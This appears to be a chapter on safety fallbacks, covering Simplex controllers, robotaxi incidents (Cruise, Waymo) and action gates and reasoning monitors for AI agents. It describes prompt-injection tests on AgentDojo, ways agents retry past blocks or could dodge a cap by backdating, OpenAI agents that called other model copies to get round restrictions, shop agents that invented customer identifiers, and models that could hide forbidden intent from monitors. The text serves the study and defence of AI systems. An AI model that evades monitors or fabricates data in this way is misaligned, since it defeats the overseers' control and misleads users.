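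Nesti and colleagues therefore separate the two on one computer, using a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts. One part runs the neural network under an ordinary operating system such as Linux. In the other, a system built for precise timing handles the safety-critical work of reading the sensors, operating the motors, monitoring and backup control. If the network's command is unsafe or misses its deadline, the backup controller takes over. Passing data between the two parts takes time, so engineers have to increase the switching distance to allow for it. An extra 50 milliseconds adds 1 metre for the delivery vehicle.

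They tested the design on a pendulum that has to balance upright and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, they could calculate part of the recoverable set from the equations of motion. Equations that cover every unsafe situation are hard to write for the rover, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from nearby objects. The fallback prevented failures in both systems, but the rover's limits are only as good as its designers' judgement.

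All these designs fail if the decision module does not know about the obstacle. If it gets its distances from the same neural network as the primary controller, and the network overlooks a pedestrian, it will find every state recoverable. An earlier design called Perception Simplex adds a separate obstacle detector that uses laser measurements and conventional geometry. Engineers can prove that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

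y ≥ kx + c

The constants k and c depend on the sensor and the software. If k were 0.01 and c were 0.1 metres, the detector would be certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. That is less than the 43.3 metres the delivery vehicle needs at 20 metres per second, so it would have to slow down to about 19 metres per second.

When this detector finds an obstacle that the network has missed, Perception Simplex can only trigger a full stop. To avoid unnecessary stops, Bansal and colleagues' Synergistic Simplex lets the safety software and the primary controller exchange information. The safety software first reports which limit the controller's command violates and requests a new one. It checks the new command and takes its own safe action only if that command fails too. The second attempt takes time, so the safety software has to request it early enough that the vehicle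 can still recover if the attempt fails.

The safety software may in turn use the network's estimate of where the lanes are, so that it can ignore an obstacle that stands safely in the next lane. Safety standards normally forbid using unverified results in this way, but Bansal and colleagues argue that it preserves the guarantees of Perception Simplex under certain conditions, such as when the lane detector and the network's obstacle detector do not depend on each other's results.

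This independence is weaker than it may seem, because both can still use the same sensor. Low sun could make a network miss a pedestrian and misplace the lane markings at once. The laser-based detector might still find the pedestrian, but the safety software could then assign her to the wrong lane.

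## Safe states, and what happens when stopping is unsafe

A state is safe if the system can remain in it with acceptably low risk, which depends on the surroundings. Standing still is safe in a parking bay, risky in a motorway lane and extremely dangerous on a railway crossing. The delivery vehicle can no longer run into the obstacle once its backup controller has stopped it, but a lorry coming up behind can still hit it, and an ambulance may be unable to get past.

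The risk also depends on how long the system has to stay there. Suppose the vehicle loses a sensor on a fast road. If it stops in its lane, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit by another vehicle. It could instead creep to a lay-by for two minutes, with a 1 in 2,000 chance per minute of a crash on the way and almost none after that.

| | Help arrives after 5 minutes | Help arrives after 30 minutes |
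|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Creep to the lay-by | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Stopping at once is better if help arrives within ten minutes, and worse if it takes longer.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can shut down safely after a fault, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. A factory robot is usually fail-safe, because cutting the power and applying the brakes leaves it harmless. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational. It can circle at a safe height only until its fuel runs low, so its backup must also be able to land it. This backup is much harder to verify than a routine that brakes in a straight line. A road vehicle is in between, because it can stop within seconds but needs working brakes and steering until then, and it may have to move again afterwards.

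### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the minimal risk condition is the state that a vehicle should reach after a fault or a crash. The vehicle may reach it by stopping in its lane, pulling over to the side of the road or driving to a parking place.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines "minimal risk condition", describes it only as a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, and the document disclaims safety as part of its scope. A vehicle can therefore reach its minimal risk condition and still be a hazard. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, similarly noted when it closed an investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise that immobilised vehicles can increase the risk of a crash, as can inappropriately hard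 braking.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent, and Koopman reconstructs the sequence of events from that analysis.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
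| −0.3 | The robotaxi's software correctly classified her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, and its software registered a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun because her body resisted the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw that the car was already pulling over |
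| 5.8 | The software responded to the wheel slip and began to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stopped for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). According to a declaration filed with the state's passenger transport regulator, CPUC (2023), it dragged her the same distance at seven miles per hour, and Cruise's representative did not disclose the manoeuvre when he described the collision by telephone the next day.

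According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software chose between pulling over and staying put after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as lateral, so the car pulled over. Cruise also reported that an error in the map data kept the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the car responded as it was designed to respond to a lateral collision.

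According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the published version of the analysis gives no reason for this design beyond the wish to reach a minimal risk condition. Leaving the lane does have a benefit, since a car that stays there after every minor scrape obstructs traffic and may cause another crash. But if dragging a person is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1 percent. Here the software had been tracking a pedestrian just before the impact, so the chance was far higher.

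Waiting for remote staff would also have caused little delay, because they connected within five seconds. Koopman argues that the car, which waited only a twentieth of a second, should have needed their approval before moving again.

A simple wheel-slip check ended the dragging, although it could not recognise a person. Koopman reports that without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as belonging to someone trapped under the car. The check limited the harm because it monitored the car's movement and did not depend on the faulty classification.

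Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road tests to reveal.

### A fleet that stops at once

Asking a person before moving makes sense for a single car after a crash, but it can cause problems when many vehicles ask at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that the way is clear and wait for the answer.

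Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), the surge came at about 5 p.m. and Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

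Neither account gives the number of confirmation requests. The number of stops is not a substitute, because some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and a request that staff answered within two minutes would not be counted. Waymo's accounts show that the requests contributed to the congestion, but not by how much. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet.

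The authority writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it probably confused stops with vehicles. It also reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes.

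A queue like this can form quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, vehicles rarely wait long, but if 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. A company that staffs for average demand will have too few people during a power cut, which raises the same question for many vehicles at once. The vehicles can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

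Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, who wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo instead added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. Marking a region this way removes a human check at some intersections where the software would previously have requested one. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can handle dark signals without that check, but Waymo has not disclosed how many of them a person had confirmed.

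Later incidents show other ways stopping can go wrong. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and according to The Republic some passengers were afraid to get out. Gioino (2026) writes that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. A summary by Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions and a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops. If such a failure did trigger the stops, each car did what its designers intended after a fault, regardless of where it was or how many others were stopping.

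On 4 July 2026, Waymo vehicles became stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. KQED reported more than 30, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported about a dozen. Waymo told NBC Palm Springs (2026) that some ran out of battery power, and tow trucks had to remove several. Standing still was harmless for ten minutes, but vehicles that stood long enough to lose power could not move again by themselves.

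In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after vehicles stopped on flooded streets, one of them in a crosswalk, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In May, it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Software that is more reluctant to enter water will probably stop in front of it more often, but the article gives no evidence that the recall update caused the November stops.

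### Half-finished work in software

Refusing the payment assistant's next action may not produce a safe state, even though the assistant has no momentum, because everything it has already done stays in place. Suppose it pays a €905 invoice in four steps.

| Step | How to undo it | What remains if the run stops after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve €905 in the budget | Release the reservation | Nobody else can spend the money |
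| 2. Mark the invoice "being paid" | Restore the earlier status | Colleagues leave the invoice alone |
| 3. Send the transfer | Ask for the money back | The records do not show that the supplier has the money |
| 4. Mark the invoice "paid" and e-mail the supplier | Restore the status and send a correction | Nothing, because the work is complete |

If an action gate blocks the transfer after the second step, it prevents a doubtful payment. But if the invoice is genuine, the supplier won't be paid, and nobody at the company will follow up because the records make it look as if the payment is being processed.

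The company can reverse the first two steps by restoring the earlier values, because it controls both records. This is called rollback, and it works only if nobody has acted on the changed records in the meantime. The company cannot roll back the transfer, because the money is in someone else's account. It needs a compensating action, a new action that counteracts the effect of an earlier one, such as asking the supplier for a refund. This may fail, especially if the supplier is a fraudster.

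Developers can reduce the damage by putting the reversible steps first and the transfer as late as possible, with all the checks before it. If the run stops early, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order, since later steps may depend on earlier ones. Database engineers use the term "saga" for a sequence of steps with matching compensating actions.

Sometimes the software cannot determine which steps took effect. If the connection fails just after the assistant sends the transfer, the bank may or may not have received it. Repeating the request could pay the invoice twice, and marking the invoice as unpaid could lead someone to pay it again. A common remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank carry out only one transfer per number. The assistant can then repeat the request without risking a second payment.

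If the software cannot safely undo or finish the work, it has to hand over to a person and tell them which steps took effect, which remain and when the deadline is. The half-finished work must be able to wait until someone decides. An invoice due next month can wait over a weekend, but salaries due today cannot. There must also be enough staff to respond, because an outage at the bank could make a thousand assistants hand over work in the same hour.

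### Agents that repair their own damage

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested how well AI agents can carry out such repairs themselves. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, each with three parts: the tool whose use triggers the rule, the condition that counts as an incident, and the remedy. For example, a rule can make the agent check, each time it has run code, whether there is a copy of a sensitive file in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive file is exposed and ends its original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future runs.

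Xiao and colleagues tried this on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The table adds up their results across risk categories.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Time to check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 considered repairable | 17 seconds |
| Controls a simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 31 seconds |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 38 seconds |

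The detection rates are high, but Xiao and colleagues classed 445 of the 567 coding incidents, or 78 percent, as irreversible. These included posting sensitive files online or deleting them. AIR checks an action only after it has happened, so in these cases it could only prevent a repeat. AIR would help the payment assistant with the records in the first two steps, but it would help with the transfer only if the bank allows a recall.

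The tests also favoured AIR, because its developers wrote the rules from the risk categories in the test data. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, AIR detected about 85 percent of the coding incidents, and some rules prescribed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 3.5 percent. It also made safe tasks take 40 to 44 percent longer.

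A more basic weakness is that the agent judges and repairs incidents it caused itself. If someone has deceived the assistant about a supplier, it may check the payment and find nothing wrong. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning. They suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a second check, but this does not help when the agent is confident and wrong.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, put monitoring, rollback and human override for robot agents in a separate software layer. With this layer, in simulated trials where conditions changed during a task, the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely fell from 100 to 22.2 percent, and recovery succeeded in 90.7 percent of cases.

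### Choosing a fallback

A fallback has to meet four criteria. The system must be able to reach it from its current state, which for the delivery vehicle must be within the recoverable set. The fallback must be sustainable until help arrives. It must not rely on the component that failed, so if the vehicle's main camera fails in city traffic, the fallback has to work without that camera. It must also be acceptable if many systems use it at once.

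| Fallback | Reachable? | Sustainable? | Independent of the camera? | Acceptable for 500 vehicles at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Almost always | For a few minutes | Yes, if the brakes need no images | No, they would block the streets |
| Pull over to the kerb | Only if there is a gap | For hours | Only if other sensors can check the gap | Until the kerb space runs out |
| Drive to the depot | Only if the way is clear | Indefinitely | No | Only if the depot has room |

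The criteria conflict, because the places where the vehicle could stay longest are also the hardest to reach without a camera. Engineers can therefore rank several fallbacks and have the vehicle use the best one available. The last fallback should depend on as little as possible, so it should not need a map, a network connection or an answer from a person. The vehicle can also use two fallbacks, stopping in its lane and then pulling over once another sensor or a remote worker has confirmed that nobody is in the way.

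The payment assistant needs a similar list. It can roll back its changes until the transfer is made, after which it can hold any further action and call a clerk. If the accounts database has failed, the assistant cannot roll back and can only hold.

Engineers can test the first three criteria on one vehicle at a time, but the fourth requires a simulation of the whole fleet. In the simulation, they can cut power or network access in one district and let every vehicle there react at once, with realistic numbers of kerb spaces, remote staff and tow trucks. They can then measure how long the streets stay blocked and whether an ambulance can still get through.

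## Monitors and action gates for AI agents that use software tools

An AI agent acts by calling tools. To pay an invoice, a payment assistant's language model writes a structured request that names a tool, such as "transfer", and gives the payee and the amount. The model cannot move money itself. Ordinary software reads the request and forwards it to the bank, so a monitor can examine the call before it has any effect. An action gate is a monitor between the model and the tool that can allow, block or change each call.

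The gate first collects the proposed call and any facts its rules refer to, such as the day's earlier payments, and then evaluates the rules. If the call passes, the gate forwards it unchanged. If it fails, the gate blocks it or replaces it with a safer call, such as one that saves an e-mail as a draft instead of sending it. After a block, the agent usually receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can then try something else.

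AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing such rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSpec as checking tool calls against rules made of triggers and predicates. The trigger determines which calls a rule applies to, and the predicate is a condition that the software evaluates as true or false. A rule for the payment assistant could have the trigger "any transfer" and the predicate "the payee would receive more than €1,000 today", and block the call if the predicate is true.

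### Rules that a program can decide

To enforce this cap, the gate needs one running total for each payee and day. It allows a transfer if the total so far plus the new amount is at most €1,000.

| Proposed transfer | Already paid to this supplier today | Total if allowed | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 to supplier A | €0 | €600 | Allows |
| €500 to supplier A | €600 | €1,100 | Blocks |
| €500 to supplier B | €0 | €500 | Allows |
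| €400 to supplier A | €600 | €1,000 | Allows |

The blocked €500 does not count towards the total, because the money never left the account. The date has to come from a clock that the assistant cannot influence. Otherwise, the assistant could get round the cap by giving a payment tomorrow's date.

Ray (2026) uses a cap like this in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a July preprint, as one of three example rules for an assistant that sends e-mails and moves money. Another rule bars the assistant from sending anything after the user has withdrawn its access. A program can check both rules by counting or looking something up. The third rule forbids e-mailing private data to anyone not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but it cannot look up whether a text contains private data. A message such as "Maria's biopsy is on Thursday" contains no account number or other pattern to search for,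 so a person, a classifier or a language model has to judge it, and any of them can be wrong.

### What a gate can enforce when actions are irreversible

Ray first assumes that the gate always receives correct answers to its queries. The gate must be sound and transparent, as in the classical theory of enforcement, and it must decide on each action before the action takes effect, after which the action cannot be undone. Under these conditions, a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's own records are enough to recognise when an action would break it.

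The rule "every payment is followed by a confirmation" fails this test. If the gate allows a proposed payment, the money is sent and the confirmation may never come. If the gate blocks the payment, it isn't transparent, because the assistant might have sent the confirmation in the next step. The edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues could enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but a gate has to respond at once. Ray shows that letting the gate replace actions as well as block them adds no new enforceable rules.

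Developers can often change the rule instead. A gate can enforce "after a payment, the assistant may do nothing else until it has sent the confirmation" by blocking every other action, because this rule is a safety property. The gate still cannot make the assistant send the confirmation, so the confirmation will be missing if the assistant crashes. Having the payment software send it automatically would be more reliable because it would not depend on the assistant.

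Ray also examines whether software can check a set of rules before anyone uses it, for instance to find out whether a rule could ever block anything. For a large class of rules whose counters only go up, including caps, quotas and withdrawn access, an algorithm can always find the answer, although it may take a long time. If the rules track two balances that can rise and fall, and test whether they have reached zero, no algorithm can find the answer in every case. A gate could still apply such rules to each call, but their author would have no general way to find out whether they could ever block anything. Developers therefore have a reason to write a limit as a daily total that resets to zero, rather than as a balance that payments lower and refunds raise.

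### Rules that need a judge

For the rule about private data, a judge gives each proposed e-mail a score, and the gate blocks the e-mail if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless e-mails. Ray applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics, which gives the lowest possible false-alarm rate for each miss rate. Combining several judges or adding more processing cannot improve on this limit if they all use the same information.

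Additional information can help a judge only if the judge uses it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user, and the instruction for the other came from the output of a tool, which an outsider could have written. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 97 percent of pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 56 percent, and one with half a billion in 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

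Even a small miss rate adds up over a long run. Let q be the probability that a proposed action breaks the rule, β the judge's miss rate and H the number of actions in the run. An unsafe action gets through at any one step with probability qβ, so the probability that at least one gets through is

risk of a run = 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

If 2 percent of proposed actions break the rule, the judge misses 5 percent of those, and the run has 50 actions, the risk that at least one violation gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)⁵⁰ = 4.9 percent. With 500 actions, it is 39 percent. To cut the 50-action risk to 1 percent, the developer would need a judge that misses about 1 percent of violations.

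The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that a block does not affect what the agent proposes next, but real agents may react to a block. Suppose the assistant rewords a blocked e-mail and retries up to three times. If the judge has a 5 percent chance of missing each of the four versions, and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent.

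Ray proves that records of an agent working without a gate cannot show how it will behave with one. The proof uses two hypothetical agents that face the same judge and behave identically until the gate blocks an action. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. Their logs without the gate would look the same, yet the second agent needs more blocks to stay safe. Stored runs are therefore of limited use for testing new monitors. A replay can show whether a gate would have blocked the dangerous action in an old run, but only a new run can show what the agent would have done next.

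### What happened when Ray reran the agent

Ray ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a gate, in 949 test episodes under each condition, and tried two judges. The tests come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for a user.

| | No gate | Gate with 7-billion-parameter judge | Gate with 3-billion-parameter judge |
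|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| User's task completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented 41 of the 45 attacks that occurred without a gate, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do, and the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks. A gate that blocked every call would have prevented all 45 attacks, so the low number of attacks is little evidence of good judgement. The larger judge interfered much less, but its reduction from 45 to 30 attacks was small enough to be due to chance. Even without a gate, the agent completed only a quarter of its tasks. A more capable agent would have more completed tasks to lose, though it might also find better ways round a block.

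In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, Ray matched each run with a gate to a run of the same task without one. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and five succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Because some attacks succeeded only with a gate, Ray concludes that blocking changes what an agent does next, sometimes for the worse. Chance may also explain some of these cases, since an agent can act differently in two runs of the same task.

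The claim that a gate "reduced attacks by 91 percent" leaves out all of this. Ray recommends that evaluators report a gate's miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, state whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked it, and run the same tasks with and without the gate.

### Recovering after a block

The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether gates help customer service agents do their job. Both use versions of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. At the end of each conversation, the benchmark compares the company's database with the correct result.

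In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small open models in 2,970 conversations. In some set-ups, a verifier checked each proposed action before it took effect, using the same language model as the agent but with different instructions. If the verifier rejected an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could revise the action. With GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94 percent of the actions that broke the rules. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and without any violation. The verifier also raised the agent's token use to between 2.0 and 2.8 times the original, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

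Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) report a much better result in *Reason Less, Verify More*. Their gates are short programs that contain no language model. One of them handles airline cancellations. The cancellation tool accepts any valid booking number, even if the airline's policy forbids cancelling that booking, so a mistake produces no error message. The gate reads the fare, booking time, insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and blocks the cancellation if the policy forbids it. With four such gates, an agent based on gpt-4o-mini completed 42.0 percent of its tasks, up from 29.6 percent. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement.

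| | Sah and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the action | A language model | A program that reads the database |
| What counts as success | Correct database and no violation on the way | Correct database |
| Success without the check | 0 to 2.6% | 29.6% |
| Success with the check | 0 to 5.3% | 42.0% |

Part of the difference comes from how task completion was measured. Under the looser measure, the airline agents that Sah and colleagues tested completed between 23 and 29 percent of their tasks without the verifier, close to the 29.6 percent for gpt-4o-mini. But the verifier did not appreciably raise completion under this measure either, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference.

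The kind of violation probably explains the rest. If a customer has no right to cancel, the correct database is one in which the booking still exists, so blocking the cancellation is most of what is needed to reach the correct result. In the shop, the most common violation was an invented identifier. In one conversation, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the shop's software accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The final database was correct, so preventing the violation could not have improved the result. A block would also have made the task harder, because the agent would have had to persuade the customer to identify themselves.

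Sah and colleagues audited the logs and found invented or unsupported data in almost 94 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's conversations in the shop. The verifier apparently missed most of these violations because it checked the wording of an action but did not track where an identifier came from. A program could check the source by rejecting any customer number that does not appear in an earlier tool result. Sah and colleagues proposed such a gate but did not test it.

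Their results are also weaker evidence that blocking harms an agent than the name "verifier tax" suggests. Safe success was rare even without the verifier, so many of the agents that did not recover from a block might have failed anyway. With a verifier, agents completed 21.3 percent of the conversations in which nothing went wrong and 18.7 percent of those in which the verifier rejected something but nothing else went wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, note that the finding rests on this one study and needs independent replication.

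The results in favour of gates also have limits. Almost all the improvement that Reddy and colleagues found came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, none of which were part of the correct solution. A gate for baggage fees blocked 42 calls, of which 40 were part of the correct solution. Because this gate was a deterministic program, it made the same mistake each time. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative. The gates did not help in the shop, where the tools already refused many forbidden calls. Success there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, which could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy but selected and tested them on the same tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks.

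If one of their gates crashes, it lets the call through. The verifier in the other study accepted an agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, though this happened in only 28 conversations. These defaults keep an experiment running, but a payment gate is safer if it blocks the call in such cases, because a delayed payment is usually easier to correct than a fraudulent one.

### Checking the plan before the first action

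A gate that examines one action at a time may block an agent halfway through a task. For example, it may block the booking of a new flight after the agent has cancelled the customer's old one. Soteria, by He and colleagues, is designed to avoid this by checking an agent's whole plan before the agent calls any tools.

The agent writes its plan as a small program with steps, branches and tool calls. A verification program then tries to prove that every tool call will receive valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it follows the rules. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a booking. The agent's plan looks up the booking, checks whether the customer made it in the last 24 hours and, if so, cancels it. But the airline also requires the agent to check that the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The plan lacks this step, so the verification fails. The agent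 then receives an explanation and writes a new plan, with up to eight retries.

An agent may depart from its verified plan and act unsafely, so Soteria also has a gate that checks each proposed call, together with the calls before it, against the same rules. If the gate blocks a call, the agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan to find a permitted way forward. The plan corresponds to the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, except that the agent is free to ignore it.

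He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks involving an airline, a shop, or files and documents. They compared it with four alternatives, including AgentSpec. The table gives the share of airline tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | No gate | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% |
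| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 26% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule in any of the tests, but He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the gate enforces, so a gate that works correctly will always score 100 percent. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, which a new user could not do before serving customers. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, since a gate could easily have reduced the number of tasks completed. Some of the gain comes from simply having a plan. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan without a gate raised safe success in the airline tests from 34 to 44 percent. Verification and reusable partial plans raised it to 50 percent, and adding the gate raised it to 60 percent.

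Soteria can also handle some rules about what must happen later. In the file tasks, an agent must reread each file after writing it. Soteria verifies a plan only if the rereading follows on every path that completes the task, and it checks at the end whether any required step is still outstanding. This does not contradict Ray's theorem, because if the agent crashes after writing a file, the gate cannot make it reread the file, just as it cannot make the payment assistant send a confirmation. But an agent that starts with a complete plan is more likely to finish, and the final check reveals omissions.

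Someone still has to write the rules. A language model drafted them from the company's written policy, and He and colleagues then spent a few hours on each set of tasks, mostly reading the policy and checking the draft. This work is worth doing because, as Dantas and colleagues report, only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning on one benchmark. Planning also costs money. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents without any gate, partly because the agent wrote a new plan each time the customer replied. On the file tasks, which needed only one plan each, Soteria was sometimes cheaper than the alternatives.

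### Monitors that read actions and reasoning

These gates all need rules written in advance. This is realistic for a payment assistant with a handful of tools, but a coding agent can run any command on a computer, so nobody can list every harmful combination. Developers therefore also use language models as monitors. Such a monitor reads what an agent has done and often its chain of thought, the reasoning that the agent's model writes down before it acts.

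An agent's written reasoning can help a monitor judge an ambiguous action. A command that copies a folder of passwords could be part of a backup or a theft. If the agent has written that it needs the passwords to get past a restriction, the monitor has much better evidence of which it is.

OpenAI's monitoring has moved closer to real time during 2026. In March, the company described a system that reviewed sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after the sessions ended. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen, done and written in its reasoning, and the system passed serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The system covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. Among other things, it found agents that had called other copies of the model to get round restrictions.

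In July, OpenAI described a monitor for running agent sessions. It checks the whole sequence of actions, rather than one action at a time, for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. The user knows the most about the task, but may also be quick to approve because they want it finished.

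OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system that the company introduced for its own research after the break-in at Hugging Face. It works in stages:

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token that it produces.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators that use more computing power examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the whole course of the run. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
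3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the suspicious activity has surfaced.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the activity.

Staging matters because the first detectors run so often. Even one false alarm per 100,000 tokens would mean ten in a million-token run.

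Even if everything goes to plan, up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. At the rate OpenAI's agents read secrets in July, they could read about 170 in that time. The system is therefore suited to harm that builds up slowly. It cannot replace a gate for actions that cause immediate harm, such as a transfer to a fraudster, because the money would be gone before the alert arrived.

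OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August, the requirement has covered all internal use of Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, with tools. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, although the figure varies widely. OpenAI says it will not charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

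OpenAI did not publish the system's miss rate or false-alarm rate with these details. The 30 minutes is a target, and the company has not said how often it meets it. Without these figures, outsiders can judge the system's design but not how well it works.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on the agent's model writing down what matters. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, Gizmodo reports. One reason it is fragile is that a model penalised in training for writing about forbidden actions might learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still carry them out. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade the reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by accident with several models. Its analyses showed no clear loss of readability in those cases,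 though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

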